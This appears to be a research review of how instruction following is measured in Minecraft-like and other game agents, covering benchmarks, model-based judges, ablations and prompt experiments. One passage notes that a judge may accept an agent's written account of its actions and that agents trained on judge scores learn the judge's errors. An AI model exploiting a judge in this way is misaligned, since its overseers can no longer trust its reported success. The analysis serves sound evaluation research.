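- For some tasks, the on-screen text that signals success must stay visible for several seconds. An agent that opens the right menu by accident and closes it again no longer passes.
- In a subset of tasks, the agent may perform only a limited number of actions after finishing. This tests whether it recognises that it has finished, which matters when a user wants to give the next instruction.
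- In sequences, the agent receives each new instruction once it has completed the last, and it must complete every one. If an agent had an independent 80% chance at each step, it would finish a five-step sequence only 33% of the time.

The requirement to stop is partly a convention, because a player who hears "collect wood" and keeps collecting has not disobeyed. SIMA 2's training included examples of stopping. But an agent that stops at the right moment is less likely to have succeeded by accident. Google DeepMind reports that SIMA 1 succeeds less often on the new tests than on the old ones, so percentages from the two technical reports are not directly comparable.

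These rules make it harder for a model to score well by doing what it would have done anyway, but quantifying controllability still requires comparing results under different instructions, or with and without an instruction (a no-language ablation).

### MCU: thousands of tasks and an automatic judge

Strict rules take time to write, which limits how many tasks a team can test. Zheng and colleagues built MCU (Minecraft Universe; ICML 2025) to cover far more of Minecraft. They argue that BASALT's approach doesn't scale because it depends on human ratings. In MCU, language models set up the tasks and score them.

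Zheng and colleagues also criticise MineDojo's tasks. Besides introducing MineCLIP, MineDojo supplied 1,581 tasks that a program can check and 1,560 creative tasks described in words. They say that only the checkable tasks can be run as tests, that many tasks repeat each other ("build a nether portal" and "make a nether portal"), and that many of the creative ones are beyond even human players. Their examples include a life-sized replica of the player's own house and a working calculator made of redstone, Minecraft's equivalent of electrical wiring. This overstates the difficulty of the calculator, which dedicated players have built, but it would be a poor test for current agents. The criticism of the creative tasks doesn't apply to Google DeepMind's evaluation of SIMA 2, which uses 50 of MineDojo's checkable tasks about combat, mining and crafting and runs each from 15 starting configurations.

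MCU contains 3,452 atomic tasks in 11 categories and 41 subcategories. An atomic task is only a goal, such as "mine stone", with no tool or weather specified. Zheng and colleagues took tasks from earlier benchmarks and the Minecraft wiki, generated others from the game's data (for example, a "craft" task for each craftable item), and added ideas from players and language models. They removed duplicates and tasks that were too hard for people.

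Testers can join atomic tasks with "and" or "or", and can add conditions about when, where or how to do them. Joining pairs with "and" alone gives almost six million combinations, though many are arbitrary, such as "Find melon AND mine lodestone". The scoring of combinations is lenient. For "or", the judge takes the higher of the parts' scores. For "and", it averages them, so an agent that finds the melon and ignores the lodestone can get half marks. SIMA 2 would count the same performance on a sequence of tasks as a failure.

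Each test needs a starting state, which GPT-4o writes as a list of game commands. For "feed a sheep", the commands put wheat in the player's inventory and a sheep nearby. The prompt requires more materials than necessary, because language models are unreliable with quantities, and forbids giving the player the finished item in a crafting task. GPT-4o then reviews the commands, which can catch errors such as a sheep hunt with only cows. The game runs the commands, and any error messages go back to GPT-4o for another attempt. Running without errors confirms that the scene loads, but only GPT-4o's review checks whether an agent can complete the task from there.

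Once an agent has played, GPT-4o also judges the video. Before it looks at any frames, it writes criteria for the particular task under six headings:

- Task progress: how many of the key steps the agent completed.
- Action control: whether it avoided unrelated or useless actions.
- Material usage: whether it chose and used the right materials.
- Task efficiency: whether it avoided needless repetition.
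- Error recognition: whether it noticed and corrected its mistakes.
- Creative attempts: whether it tried anything inventive.

"Action control" here means tidiness, not controllability. The judge receives one frame in every 30, or one every 1.5 seconds of play. It gives evidence and a score between 0 and 1 under each heading.

### What the 91.5% agreement measures

Zheng and colleagues report that their judge agrees with people 91.5% of the time. To get this figure, they collected 500 videos of agents and people attempting 60 tasks, and asked 20 expert players to compare pairs of videos of the same task. For each of the six headings, a player could choose A, B, "tie" or "both are bad". The researchers kept only the pairs where the player had chosen A or B, which left 236, and checked whether the judge had given the same video the higher score. This produced an F1 score for each heading:

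| Heading | F1 |
|---|---|
| Task progress | 84 |
| Action control | 96 |
| Error recognition | 86 |
| Creative attempts | 100 |
| Task efficiency | 92 |
| Material usage | 91 |

The mean of the six is 91.5, but the figure for whether the agent did the task is 84. Even that figure covers only pairs in which a person saw a clear difference, and some pairs compare a human player with an agent, which is probably easy to judge. Removing pairs rated "both are bad" also removed many of the cases where a judge could mistake failure for success.

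The judge's accuracy also depends on the activity. On task progress, it scored 100 for survival and exploration but 62 for crafting, where success may depend on a small icon in a menu. Another vision-language model, MiniCPM, scored 80 on crafting as the judge but did worse overall.

A second test is more informative because players rated videos one at a time instead of choosing between them. The researchers correlated 227 of these ratings with the judge's. The correlation was 0.78 for task progress, close to the 0.83 between two people who rated the same video. For creativity, it was only 0.63, despite the perfect F1 score in the first test. The pairs that survived the filter in that test may have differed so plainly in creativity that they were easy to judge.

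### What MCU's scores show about agents

Zheng and colleagues tested four agents. STEVE-1 received text, and GROOT received a video of someone doing the task. The other two were versions of VPT that received no instruction, one trained by imitation and one trained further by reinforcement learning to obtain diamonds. The table gives average task progress on 30 atomic tasks and five combined ones. These averages were recalculated from the individual task scores in the *MCU* paper, because several of its printed averages don't match those scores. For example, the printed combat average for STEVE-1 is 0.54, but the agent's five combat scores average 0.38.

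| Tasks | GROOT (video) | STEVE-1 (text) | VPT, imitation (no instruction) | VPT, diamonds (no instruction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Tool use | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Crafting | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Mining | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Combat | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Building | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Combined | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

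On navigation, tool use and combat, the imitation-trained VPT did slightly better with no instruction than STEVE-1 did with one. This is partly because GPT-4o was prompted to create starting states with creatures within four blocks of the player, and an agent that has a sword in its hand and a zombie in front of it has little need for an instruction to fight. The diamond-trained VPT scored 0.90 on making a crafting table from scratch, twice the score of STEVE-1 or GROOT, because its training had rewarded it for making one on the way to diamonds.

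The instruction probably made more difference to simple gathering. STEVE-1 scored 0.85 on dirt and 0.95 on grass, compared with 0.30 and 0.50 for the imitation-trained VPT. Some of that gap could come from STEVE-1's extra training, since the two agents are different networks.

Zheng and colleagues ran GROOT ten times each on simple and hard versions of six tasks. Its average task progress was 0.50 on the simple versions and 0.36 on the hard ones. In the simple version of "sleep in bed", the bed stands directly in front of the agent on an empty plain, and GROOT scored 0.85. In the hard version, the agent and the bed are inside a house, and GROOT scored 0.50. It sometimes opened a chest or left the house instead. An agent that responded well to the goal would be less affected by the chest, so this drop is some evidence about control as well as skill.

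MCU-Turbo, a standard set of 100 tasks, gives a broader comparison:

| Agent | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 | 31.4% | 23.1% |
| VPT, imitation (no instruction) | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| VPT, diamonds (no instruction) | 25.9% | 21.0% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 25.6% | 20.9% |

STEVE-1 beats the uninstructed VPT by 2.3 percentage points on the simple tasks and 0.1 on the hard ones. JARVIS-VLA, a vision-language-action model, comes last. A high MCU score therefore shows that an agent tends to do useful things in a scene prepared for a task. Researchers could turn MCU into a test of control by keeping each starting state and adding a second instruction for a different task.

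### How model judges go wrong

A general vision-language model can score a recording of any task that someone can describe, so the reliability of model judges matters well beyond MCU. Simple agreement with people is a misleading measure of reliability. Luo and colleagues point out that a judge that usually approves will look accurate when faults are rare. If 95 attempts in 100 succeed, a judge that approves everything agrees with people 95% of the time but detects no failures. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of successes the judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so the same judge scores 50%, equal to a coin toss.

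*SWE-Game* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a video judge with programs that inspect the game's internal state. Coding agents made the games, and people labelled 1,200 behaviours in 100 of them as correct or defective. The programs reached a balanced accuracy of 92.6% and the video judge 78.4%. The judge missed about a quarter of the defects. Some defects are hard to notice in a video, such as spikes that look right but don't hurt the player.

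Chen and colleagues also ran each game for the same length of time with no player input, and didn't count an achievement if it happened anyway. Researchers could apply the same check to instruction following by not counting any success that also occurs when the agent receives no instruction.

Robot videos show the direction of the errors more clearly. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources and found that they tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous. Letting them reason for longer didn't help, and zooming in on the part of the picture that decided the outcome helped by only about two percentage points. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and GPT-4o, the model behind MCU's judge, had 0.69. Models did well when success depended on an object visibly moving, but none did better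 than 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on whether two parts touch.

Model judges can be most generous to weak performers. In *WMEval* (2026), a model judge and three people scored how well computer-generated worlds matched their descriptions. For the reference scenes, which came from an ordinary game engine, the judge gave 0.92 and the people 0.90. For the two weakest generators, the judge gave 0.73 and 0.78, while the people gave 0.51 and 0.52. The judge still ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the people, so *WMEval* uses the judge's scores only to compare systems. If judges of game agents behave the same way, they will overstate how often a poor agent succeeds, even when they rank it correctly.

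*PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) contains the nearest test on gameplay, although it measures progress through a game rather than obedience to an instruction. A judge model, Qwen3.5-9B, identifies visible events, such as a higher score or a new level, and a fixed rule converts these into one of five levels of progress. Six people rated 60 videos on the same scale. The judge was within one level of a person's rating in 90.4% of comparisons, and people were within one level of each other in 93.0%. This is a loose standard, because a judge that always chose the second-lowest level would meet it for every video that people placed in the bottom three, and agents in this benchmark rarely got further. Agreement fell to 77.3% when Varghese and colleagues replaced the judge with a larger model, Gemma-4-31B.

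Rewording the judge's instructions can replace one kind of error with another. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in the physical world, describes a judge that approved 26.1% of the failures in a set of robot clips. After researchers tuned its prompt on three demonstrations, it approved none of those failures, but it recognised only 68.8% of the successes. The review also reports that text next to the frames can sway a judge. An agent such as SIMA 2 writes out its reasoning, so a judge that reads this alongside the video could accept the agent's account of what it did.

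Some researchers also ask a judge to explain why an agent failed. *AtariBench* (2026) does this for Atari games, but warns that the judge can misread the picture and that an agent's stated reasons may not fully explain its actions.

Errors do the most damage when an agent learns from the judge's scores, as SIMA 2 does in some experiments with a Gemini model as the judge, because the agent can learn whatever the judge mistakes for success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a robot experiment in which training against a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised failures in which the robot acted on an object the instruction hadn't named by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of completed tasks improved success without a significant rise in these wrong-object failures. To catch such problems, Luo and colleagues recommend checking any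 improvement with scenarios, game-state checks and human reviewers that played no part in the training.

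## Experiments that change only the instruction

The most direct test of control is to run the same agent many times in similar situations and change only the instruction. Counting the items the agent collects is often enough to show the effect, without a judge model.

Few teams have published such comparisons for game agents. An early one appears in an appendix to the VPT paper.

### VPT and seven sentences

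People who post Minecraft videos often talk while they play, and some announce what they are about to do. Baker and colleagues had closed captions for about 17,000 hours of their footage. They divided this footage into 30-second chunks and trained a smaller version of VPT on the frames and captions. A text encoder turned each chunk's captions into a vector, and the model added a processed version of that vector to its encoding of every frame in the chunk.

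Captions are weak training data because players talk about many things besides their next move, and every frame in a chunk gets the same text. If a player chops a tree for 20 seconds and then mentions sheep, the model also receives the remark about sheep with the frames of chopping.

To test the result, the researchers gave the model one of seven sentences, such as "I'm going to collect seeds", and let it play for five minutes. They ran 1,000 episodes for each sentence. Four kinds of behaviour changed clearly:

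- The sentences about exploring and finding water made the agent travel farther from its starting point.
- The sentence about seeds led it to collect more seeds. It also travelled more, probably because the grass that yields seeds doesn't grow everywhere.
- The sentence about wood led it to collect more oak logs.
- The sentences about dirt and digging led it to collect more dirt.

Other requests had no visible effect. The researchers couldn't get the agent to pick flowers or hunt animals, and after watching videos of it they weren't convinced that the instruction "I'm going to make a house" brought it any closer to building one.

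They also gave the agent an open crafting window, materials and an instruction naming one item to make. The instruction had no significant effect on what the agent made. With the materials for a stone pickaxe, it often made one even when asked for the weaker wooden pickaxe. Human players usually craft tools in a fixed order, so the materials alone predict the next item well. *Game-TARS* (2025), which describes an agent for many kinds of games, also uses the term "behavioral inertia" for such habits and treats them as a problem to fix through training.

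Baker and colleagues concluded that their model's steerability was "still too weak to be practically useful". This is compatible with the four clear effects, because with 1,000 episodes per sentence, even a small difference between averages is statistically significant. A user, however, needs the instruction to work in the one game they are playing.

### STEVE-1 against agents without its training

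Lifshitz and colleagues took similar measurements of STEVE-1, running 10 episodes of two and a half minutes for each prompt. They compared it with a version of VPT that received no instruction, and with the published results for the caption-trained VPT, which had played for twice as long. The first two columns below show STEVE-1's results with the relevant text as a multiple of each older agent's results. The third column compares the two older agents with each other, using the ratio of the first two columns.

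| | STEVE-1 ÷ uninstructed VPT | STEVE-1 ÷ caption-trained VPT | Caption-trained ÷ uninstructed VPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 | 3.3 | 23 |
| Seeds | 22 | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Wood | 4.9 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Distance travelled | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

The ratios for dirt are so large partly because VPT rarely collects dirt by default. STEVE-1 collected an average of 26.7 blocks with its best prompt, so a ratio of 75 means the uninstructed agent averaged about a third of a block or less. Because that average is so small, a few accidental blocks would change the ratio a great deal.

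By contrast, the caption-trained VPT, when told to chop wood, collected only about 1.1 times as many logs in five minutes as the uninstructed VPT did in half that time. This is consistent with Baker and colleagues' finding that the sentence increased wood collection. They compared one network under different sentences, whereas the uninstructed agent here is a different network with extra training on early-game videos, in which players chop a lot of trees.

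STEVE-1 is also a different network from either version of VPT, so some of its advantage may come from additional skill. But skill doesn't explain as easily why STEVE-1 collected fewer logs than the uninstructed agent when the prompt was about something else, such as breaking a flower. Better tree-chopping skills wouldn't reduce the number of logs, but an instruction that draws the agent away from trees would.

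### How much dirt counts as following the instruction?

Comparing prompts within STEVE-1 keeps the network the same. Lifshitz and colleagues counted the dirt the model collected under five prompts, the longest of which was "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt". The ratios in the third and fourth columns are calculated from their averages.

| Prompt | Average dirt | "Get dirt" ÷ this | Long prompt ÷ this | 95% confidence interval |
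|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | 26.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 19.9 to 33.5 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 1 | 2.9 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 3.4 | 9.9 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | 13 | 38 | −0.2 to 1.6 |

Depending on the comparison, "get dirt" makes STEVE-1 collect 2.4, 3.4 or 13 times as much dirt. The 13-fold difference is relative to a request unrelated to dirt, and it shows that text can turn the agent towards digging or away from it. The 2.4-fold difference is between two requests that both involve digging, so it is a stricter test of whether the agent distinguishes between them. The lower ratio may not mean that the agent failed to follow the instruction, since Minecraft's soil is usually only a few blocks deep and an agent that dug straight down would soon be digging stone.

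The ratio of 13 is also uncertain. The interval for "break a flower" extends below zero, although a count of blocks can't be negative, because it comes from applying a symmetric formula to ten episodes. The ratio would be about 6 if the true average were 1.6, the top of the interval, and could be arbitrarily large if the average were close to zero.

Subtracting gives more stable numbers. Changing "break a flower" to "get dirt" adds 8.5 blocks, and changing "get dirt" to the long prompt adds another 17.5. Rewording the request therefore adds about twice as many blocks as asking for dirt does.

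Lifshitz and colleagues wrote the long prompts by stringing together related phrases, as users of image generators do. With these prompts, the agent also collected 1.6 times as much wood and 3.3 times as many seeds, although the prompt for seeds included the odd request to "run around in circles getting seeds from bushes". The gain in dirt may be partly due to the agent following the request for "a ton of dirt", or repetition may have produced a goal vector closer to footage of digging. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A benchmark that used only "get dirt" would have measured about a third of what the same network could collect in the same time.

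### Eleven goals and eleven measures

Item counts can't measure success at a goal like "look at the sky". For a broader test, Lifshitz and colleagues chose eleven short goals, including that one, swimming, breaking leaves and opening the inventory. They ran STEVE-1 with each goal, then scored each set of episodes against all eleven using the MineCLIP distance, which compares a goal with what appears on screen.

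The result is an 11-by-11 grid of scores. Each row is a measure, such as how closely the episodes resembled swimming, and each column is a goal the agent received. If the agent follows its goals, the best score in the swimming row falls in the column where its goal was to swim. An agent that ignored its goals would get about one of the eleven rows right by luck. STEVE-1 got nine right; it confused digging with getting dirt, and swimming with going underwater.

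That grid used video clips as goals. When the researchers repeated the test with written prompts, the best score in most rows was in the right column.

The researchers also watched the videos from the first grid and recorded how often the agent achieved each goal. Eight of the eleven rows were right. In the other three, the agent broke wood more than leaves, explored more than it swam, and swam more than it went underwater. The confusion between digging and dirt did not appear, so it may have come from MineCLIP rather than the agent. It is also doubtful that this was an error, because a player can't get dirt without digging. The trouble with going underwater appeared by both methods, which makes it more likely to be real, though the researchers warn that their judgements were subjective.

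### SIMA 1 with and without language

Experiments that swap one prompt for another show that instructions affect an agent's behaviour, but they don't show how much its score on a large set of tasks depends on those instructions. To measure this, SIMA 1's developers ran a no-language ablation, in which they trained another agent on the same recordings with the text removed, then tested it on the same tasks without instructions. This agent could learn what players usually do in a given scene, but it had no information about which task was requested.

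A version of SIMA 1 without language input did significantly worse than SIMA 1 in all seven environments. The developers concluded that SIMA 1 was using language and that an agent couldn't pass most of their tests by doing whatever seemed plausible.

This experiment changes more than the instruction, because it compares two separately trained networks. Deleting the text from SIMA 1's input would keep the network the same, but the agent might then fail only because the input was unlike those it was trained on. An agent trained without text is a better guide to how much an agent can do from habit alone.

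The developers also chose a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, ranging from "walk forward" to identifying new animals with a visor, and gave them to people who had experience with the game. The judges didn't know that they were watching people. The success rates were 34% for SIMA 1, 11% for the agent without language and 60% for the players. One way to summarise these figures is to ask how much of the distance between the uninstructed agent and the players SIMA 1 covered:

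(34 − 11) / (60 − 11) = 23 / 49 ≈ 47%

This index uses 11% as the score SIMA 1 would get if it ignored its instructions. But the agent trained without language may have different default behaviour, and the developers trained it only once, compared with three times for SIMA 1.

It also treats 60% as the highest possible score. That figure reflects the judges' strictness as well as the players' ability, because some of the players' failures came from the strict rule against irrelevant actions. For example, players opened the starship menu before recharging a mining beam, or entered analysis mode when told to mine oxygen.

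More importantly, the index can't separate control from skill. A clumsy agent that understands every instruction and an expert player that often ignores instructions could both score 34% and get an index of 47%, though they would need very different improvements. It is safer to say that SIMA 1 scored 23 percentage points higher than an agent without language. If that agent's 11% is a fair estimate of how often habit alone succeeds, about two-thirds of SIMA 1's successes depended on the instruction.

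### The same request in other words

Users don't know which phrases an agent was trained on. Lifshitz and colleagues tested how much STEVE-1 depends on familiar words by deleting every instruction that contained "dirt" or "dig" from the training data for its prior, the small network that translates text into a visual goal. This removed about 10% of the instructions. The retrained agent could still dig holes and get dirt on request, though it did slightly worse on all tasks. MineCLIP had already learned what these words mean from narrated videos, so the prior only needed to learn the general mapping from text to visual goals.

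In *CrafText Benchmark*, Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues (2025) tested rewording on a larger scale. They used Craftax, a simplified two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft, and had GPT-4 write five or six versions of each instruction. The agents learned the game by reinforcement learning over 48 hours and were not behaviour foundation models. The researchers then tested them on the same goals in new wording, running each instruction in 50 worlds.

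Rewording the instruction reduced success from 40% to 36% for an agent that received an encoded version of it, from 43% to 35% for one that used it to adjust how the network processed images, and from 45% to 35% for one that followed a plan GPT-4 had written from it. The last drop may have occurred because the new wording led GPT-4 to write an unfamiliar plan. However, the agent with the plan did best of all on goals that combined familiar objects in new ways, with 28% success, so planning helped with new tasks even though it made the agent more sensitive to wording.

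For a fourth agent, Dynalang, the paper reports a fall from 15% to 5%, but none of Dynalang's results by type of task fell by more than seven points. An overall average can't fall further than all of its parts unless the mix of tasks changes, so one of these figures may be wrong.

The quality of the rewording also affects what the test measures. One reworded instruction to put a stone beside a furnace includes the phrase "thy charge is to take a stone", which few players would type. Another changes the task by replacing the left of the furnace with the north as the place to put the stone. An agent that followed the new instruction exactly would fail if the scoring program still checked the left side.

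Evidence from outside open-world games suggests that unusual phrasing can still hurt agents built on large language models, although they should cope with it better. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tests language models in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents act by text, using 226 instructions, each reworded in 29 ways. The success rate fell from 80.7% to 63.8% in one comparison and from 82.1% to 60.1% in another, even though these models were only prompted, not trained on the original phrases.

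Google DeepMind gives examples of SIMA 2 following instructions in German, interpreting an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree, and going to a particular room when the user describes the route in several steps. These examples show that SIMA 2 can interpret such requests, but Google DeepMind doesn't give success rates, so it is unclear whether the agent follows them as reliably as plain English sentences.

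### Adding detail to the request

A longer instruction can also tell the agent how to do the task. *Lumine* includes a small experiment of this kind in the open-world game Genshin Impact. From the same starting state, the researchers gave a version of the agent either a general instruction or a detailed one, with these results:

| Task | General instruction | Detailed instruction | What the detail added |
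|---|---|---|---|
| Collect an item floating in the air | 20% | 100% | Climb the pillar on the right first |
| Collect an item floating on water | 0% | 20% | Switch character and freeze the water |
| Collect iron ore | 40% | 100% | Hit the rock, then pick up what falls |
| Open a chest behind a wind barrier | 40% | 80% | Activate a wind current to get in |

The agent climbed the pillar and collected the item every time it was told how, so its failures with the general instruction came mostly from not working out the method. A benchmark that used only the general instruction would not have shown this.

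However, each task normally had only five attempts, so the rise from 0% to 20% is a single success. The researchers also presented the four tasks as a case study of improvement, so the average gain over a random selection of tasks could be smaller.

### Instructions about what not to do

Prohibitions are a stricter test of whether an agent understands language, because the forbidden object appears in the instruction. An agent that responds only to the nouns in "collect wood but leave the sheep alone" may go straight to the sheep.

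There is little evidence from games on whether agents obey instructions that forbid something. *CrafText Benchmark* includes instructions such as "Craft a wooden pickaxe but avoid making a stone pickaxe", but Volovikova and colleagues don't score them separately. This example is also a weak test. A player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine the stone for a stone pickaxe, and the episode ends as soon as the scoring program confirms success. If the program confirms success when the wooden pickaxe appears, the agent has no chance to break the rule.

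The clearest measurements come from robotics. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) compared positive and negative instructions to robot arms in the same simulated scenes. In one case, the arm had to put any food except the chips on a plate. An attempt succeeded only if the arm completed the task without violating the restriction. π0.5, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 2.6% of attempts with negative instructions. An arm that picked one of three foods at random would avoid the chips two times out of three, so such a low score suggests that naming an object made the arm more likely to choose it.

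Li and colleagues then added a few small trainable layers to the part of the model that processes language and images. They left the rest of the model unchanged, including the part that generates movements, and used no new demonstrations. The success rate rose to 88.5%. The model must therefore already have had the necessary skills, and the original failure was one of control. But they trained the layers on a particular set of negative instructions, so the improvement doesn't show that the model would follow new instructions containing "except" or "don't".

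The same design would work in Minecraft. Researchers could place an agent in a field of flowers with a few trees and compare how many flowers it picks after the instructions "collect flowers", "collect wood" and "collect wood but don't pick any flowers". If the agent picked more flowers after the third instruction than after the second, the prohibition would be having the opposite of its intended effect.

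### Requests that the agent cannot carry out

STEVE-1 cannot refuse an instruction or ask a question, even when it should, because it can only press keys and move the mouse. If told to punch a cow when there is none, it may punch another animal instead. Lifshitz and colleagues consider such substitutions helpful when the request is impossible and harmful when it is achievable. Someone who wants meat may be satisfied with a pig, but someone testing whether the agent understood "cow" should count punching a pig as a failure.

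*Plancraft* (2024), a test of planning with Minecraft's crafting rules, gives language-model agents an explicit way to decline. Some of its tasks are impossible, and an agent gets credit for those only if it outputs the action "impossible", which ends the attempt. *Plancraft* scores these decisions with F1, which penalises both failing to recognise impossible tasks and giving up on solvable ones.

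Different kinds of impossible requests may need different answers. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a robotics benchmark, includes requests to put a chair inside a mug and to put a book on a shelf while keeping it on the table. In both cases the robot should explain why it can't comply. If a user asks for their favourite snack, however, the robot should ask which one that is. SIMA 2 could respond in these ways because it can write to the user, and Google DeepMind says it can ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. The company doesn't report how often SIMA 2 asks when it should, or how often it tries an impossible task anyway.

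Robot arms often carry out the intended task even when the instruction names the wrong object. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) replaced a noun in the instruction with a random one and left the scene unchanged. In one group of tasks, a vision-language-action model still succeeded 99.0% of the time, slightly more often than with the correct instruction. In another group, where the tasks had different goals, the success rates of four models fell by 17 to 50 percentage points but stayed between 49% and 82%. The other words in the instruction may have been enough to identify some of these tasks. Still, a person would usually stop and ask if an instruction named a nonsensical object.

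### Changing the instruction during play

Changing the text halfway through an episode tests whether an instruction can redirect an agent that is already doing something else. Lifshitz and colleagues gave STEVE-1 a video goal of collecting dirt for the first 75 seconds, then switched to one of building a tower. The agent gathered dirt until the switch, then began to rise rapidly as it placed the blocks beneath itself and its supply of dirt fell. Since the researchers changed only the goal then, the timing is good evidence that the goal caused the new behaviour. They also changed written instructions during live sessions and saw the agent respond, but they present these as demonstrations and give no success rate.

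SIMA 1's tests included interruptions of this kind, but its developers didn't report a separate score for them. The *CrafText* software also allows new instructions during an episode, but the published experiments use one instruction at a time. A fuller test would vary how long the agent works on the first task, because an agent that switches after ten seconds of chopping wood may not switch after two minutes. It would also record how many seconds the agent takes to start the second task.

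## Why instructions are followed or ignored: ablations and network internals

Comparing an agent's behaviour under different instructions shows whether the instructions made a difference. To find out why, researchers have to change the agent itself. They can remove a part and see what gets worse (an ablation), or alter the numbers inside the network while the agent plays.

### What guidance adds

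Classifier-free guidance is the easiest part to remove, because setting its strength, λ, to 0 turns it off. Lifshitz and colleagues compared STEVE-1 without guidance to STEVE-1 with a tuned λ (between about 5 and 7 for wood and dirt). The guided agent collected 23 times as many seeds, 15 times as much wood and 7.5 times as much dirt, and travelled 1.7 times as far.

Nothing else differed, so guidance caused these gains. The trained network had already learned enough to collect 15 times as much wood, but it left most of that ability unused when it acted on its ordinary action probabilities. Distance travelled probably increased least because the agent runs around without being asked.

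Lifshitz and colleagues also trained a version with the goal always present, so it could not use guidance. It did slightly better on some measures than the standard version with guidance turned off, but the standard version collected two to three times as many items with guidance at λ = 3.

SIMA 1 depends less on guidance. Abi Raad and colleagues tested it without guidance in three research environments, but not in commercial games. Its success fell noticeably but stayed well above that of the agent trained without language. Training alone therefore made SIMA 1 respond to instructions, and guidance strengthened the response.

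How much guidance an agent needs may depend on whether it had goals from the start of its training. *GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent that Zheng and colleagues later tested with video instructions. The agent tended to wander during other tasks, so Cai, Zhang and colleagues subtracted the action scores it produced when instructed with a video of someone wandering. This worked best with λ at about 1.5, which amplifies the goal about 2.5 times. STEVE-1 worked best with λ at about 6.5, which amplifies it about 7.5 times.

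Cai and colleagues suspect that VPT, the model STEVE-1 is built on, learned an overly smooth mixture of behaviours from 70,000 hours of play without goals, and that a goal added later has to overcome this mixture. This is plausible, but the two agents also differ in the length of their goals and in how the goal enters the network.

### Skills and habits come from the same training

Pretraining gives an agent its default behaviour and most of its skills. Lifshitz and colleagues fine-tuned STEVE-1 from three versions of VPT and from random weights, using 100 million frames each time. The agent that started from random weights collected dirt fairly well but, unlike the others, couldn't find and chop down trees. Fine-tuning used only about 1% as much computation as pretraining, so most of STEVE-1's skill with trees probably came from VPT.

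GROOT's policy never had VPT's pretraining and still collects wood, so an agent can learn to chop trees without it. The experiment shows only how much of that pretraining a limited amount of fine-tuning can replace.

The best starting point for fine-tuning was the version of VPT that reinforcement learning had tuned to obtain diamonds. This is surprising, because Cai and colleagues report that this version first looks for trees and prepares to mine diamonds wherever they place it. It has lost most skills that don't help with that, and it ranked last among the agents they compared. Fine-tuning may be able to bring even a strong habit under control. But the tests may have favoured this version, since its clearest advantages were in chopping trees and crafting, which it does anyway. Asking it to swim would be a harder test of control.

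When Abi Raad and colleagues replaced SIMA 1's pretrained image and video networks with a vision network trained from scratch, the agent's success rate fell overall, although the drop wasn't statistically significant in three of the seven environments. Success rates alone can't show whether the weaker agent misunderstood its instructions or recognised objects less well.

Longer training helped STEVE-1 more on some tasks than others. Its travel distance and seed collection improved little after 20 million frames, while wood and dirt collection stayed roughly level until 60 million frames and then rose rapidly. Lifshitz and colleagues describe this as scaling with more data, but their dataset contained only 54 million frames, so the rise began after training had started to repeat the same recordings. The rise is therefore better evidence for the benefit of longer training than of more varied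 recordings.

Training also changed how the agent interpreted requests. When asked to look up and punch a tree for wood, a less-trained version often looked up and punched the air, while a version with more training walked to a tree first.

### How far ahead a goal can be

STEVE-1's training goals lay at most 200 steps ahead. Lifshitz and colleagues also tried limits of 100, 300 and 400 steps, and tuned λ separately for each. Performance was best with a limit of around 200 steps and declined with higher limits.

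They attribute the decline to noise. A player who will break a log in 20 seconds may first cross a stream, fight a spider and open the inventory, and knowing about the log does little to predict those key presses. The more distant the goals, the more training examples there are in which the goal doesn't help predict the action, and from these the network learns to rely on the scene alone.

The researchers measured this on short tasks such as collecting dirt. They suspect a higher limit could help with longer tasks while harming short ones, but these tests can't confirm it.

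### When a clip works and a sentence fails

STEVE-1 accepts video clips as well as sentences, so researchers can diagnose some of its failures. If the agent fails with a sentence but succeeds with a clip in the same situation, it has the skill but didn't turn the sentence into the right goal. If it fails with both, the cause is unclear, because the clip may also be poor.

Across the 30 tasks in Cai and colleagues' tests, people who compared videos rated STEVE-1 only slightly higher when it was instructed with clips rather than text (TrueSkill ratings of 25.8 and 24.6, each ± 0.8). With TrueSkill's standard settings, the version using clips would win about 58% of comparisons. Poor translation of the text therefore seems to explain only a small part of STEVE-1's failures on this broad set of tasks.

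It matters much more for some simple requests. In *STEVE-Audio*, Lenzen, Raut and Melnik (2024) kept STEVE-1's policy unchanged and trained new networks to turn sounds into goals, so that the sound of digging could serve as a request for dirt. They ran each task in ten worlds for two minutes. The last column below comes from dividing their ratios.

| Item collected | Sound ÷ text | Sound ÷ clip | Clip ÷ text |
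|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 17.7 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Dirt | 8.0 | 7.25 | 1.1 |
| Leaves | 2.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Seeds | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| Wood | 1.8 | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| Cobblestone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

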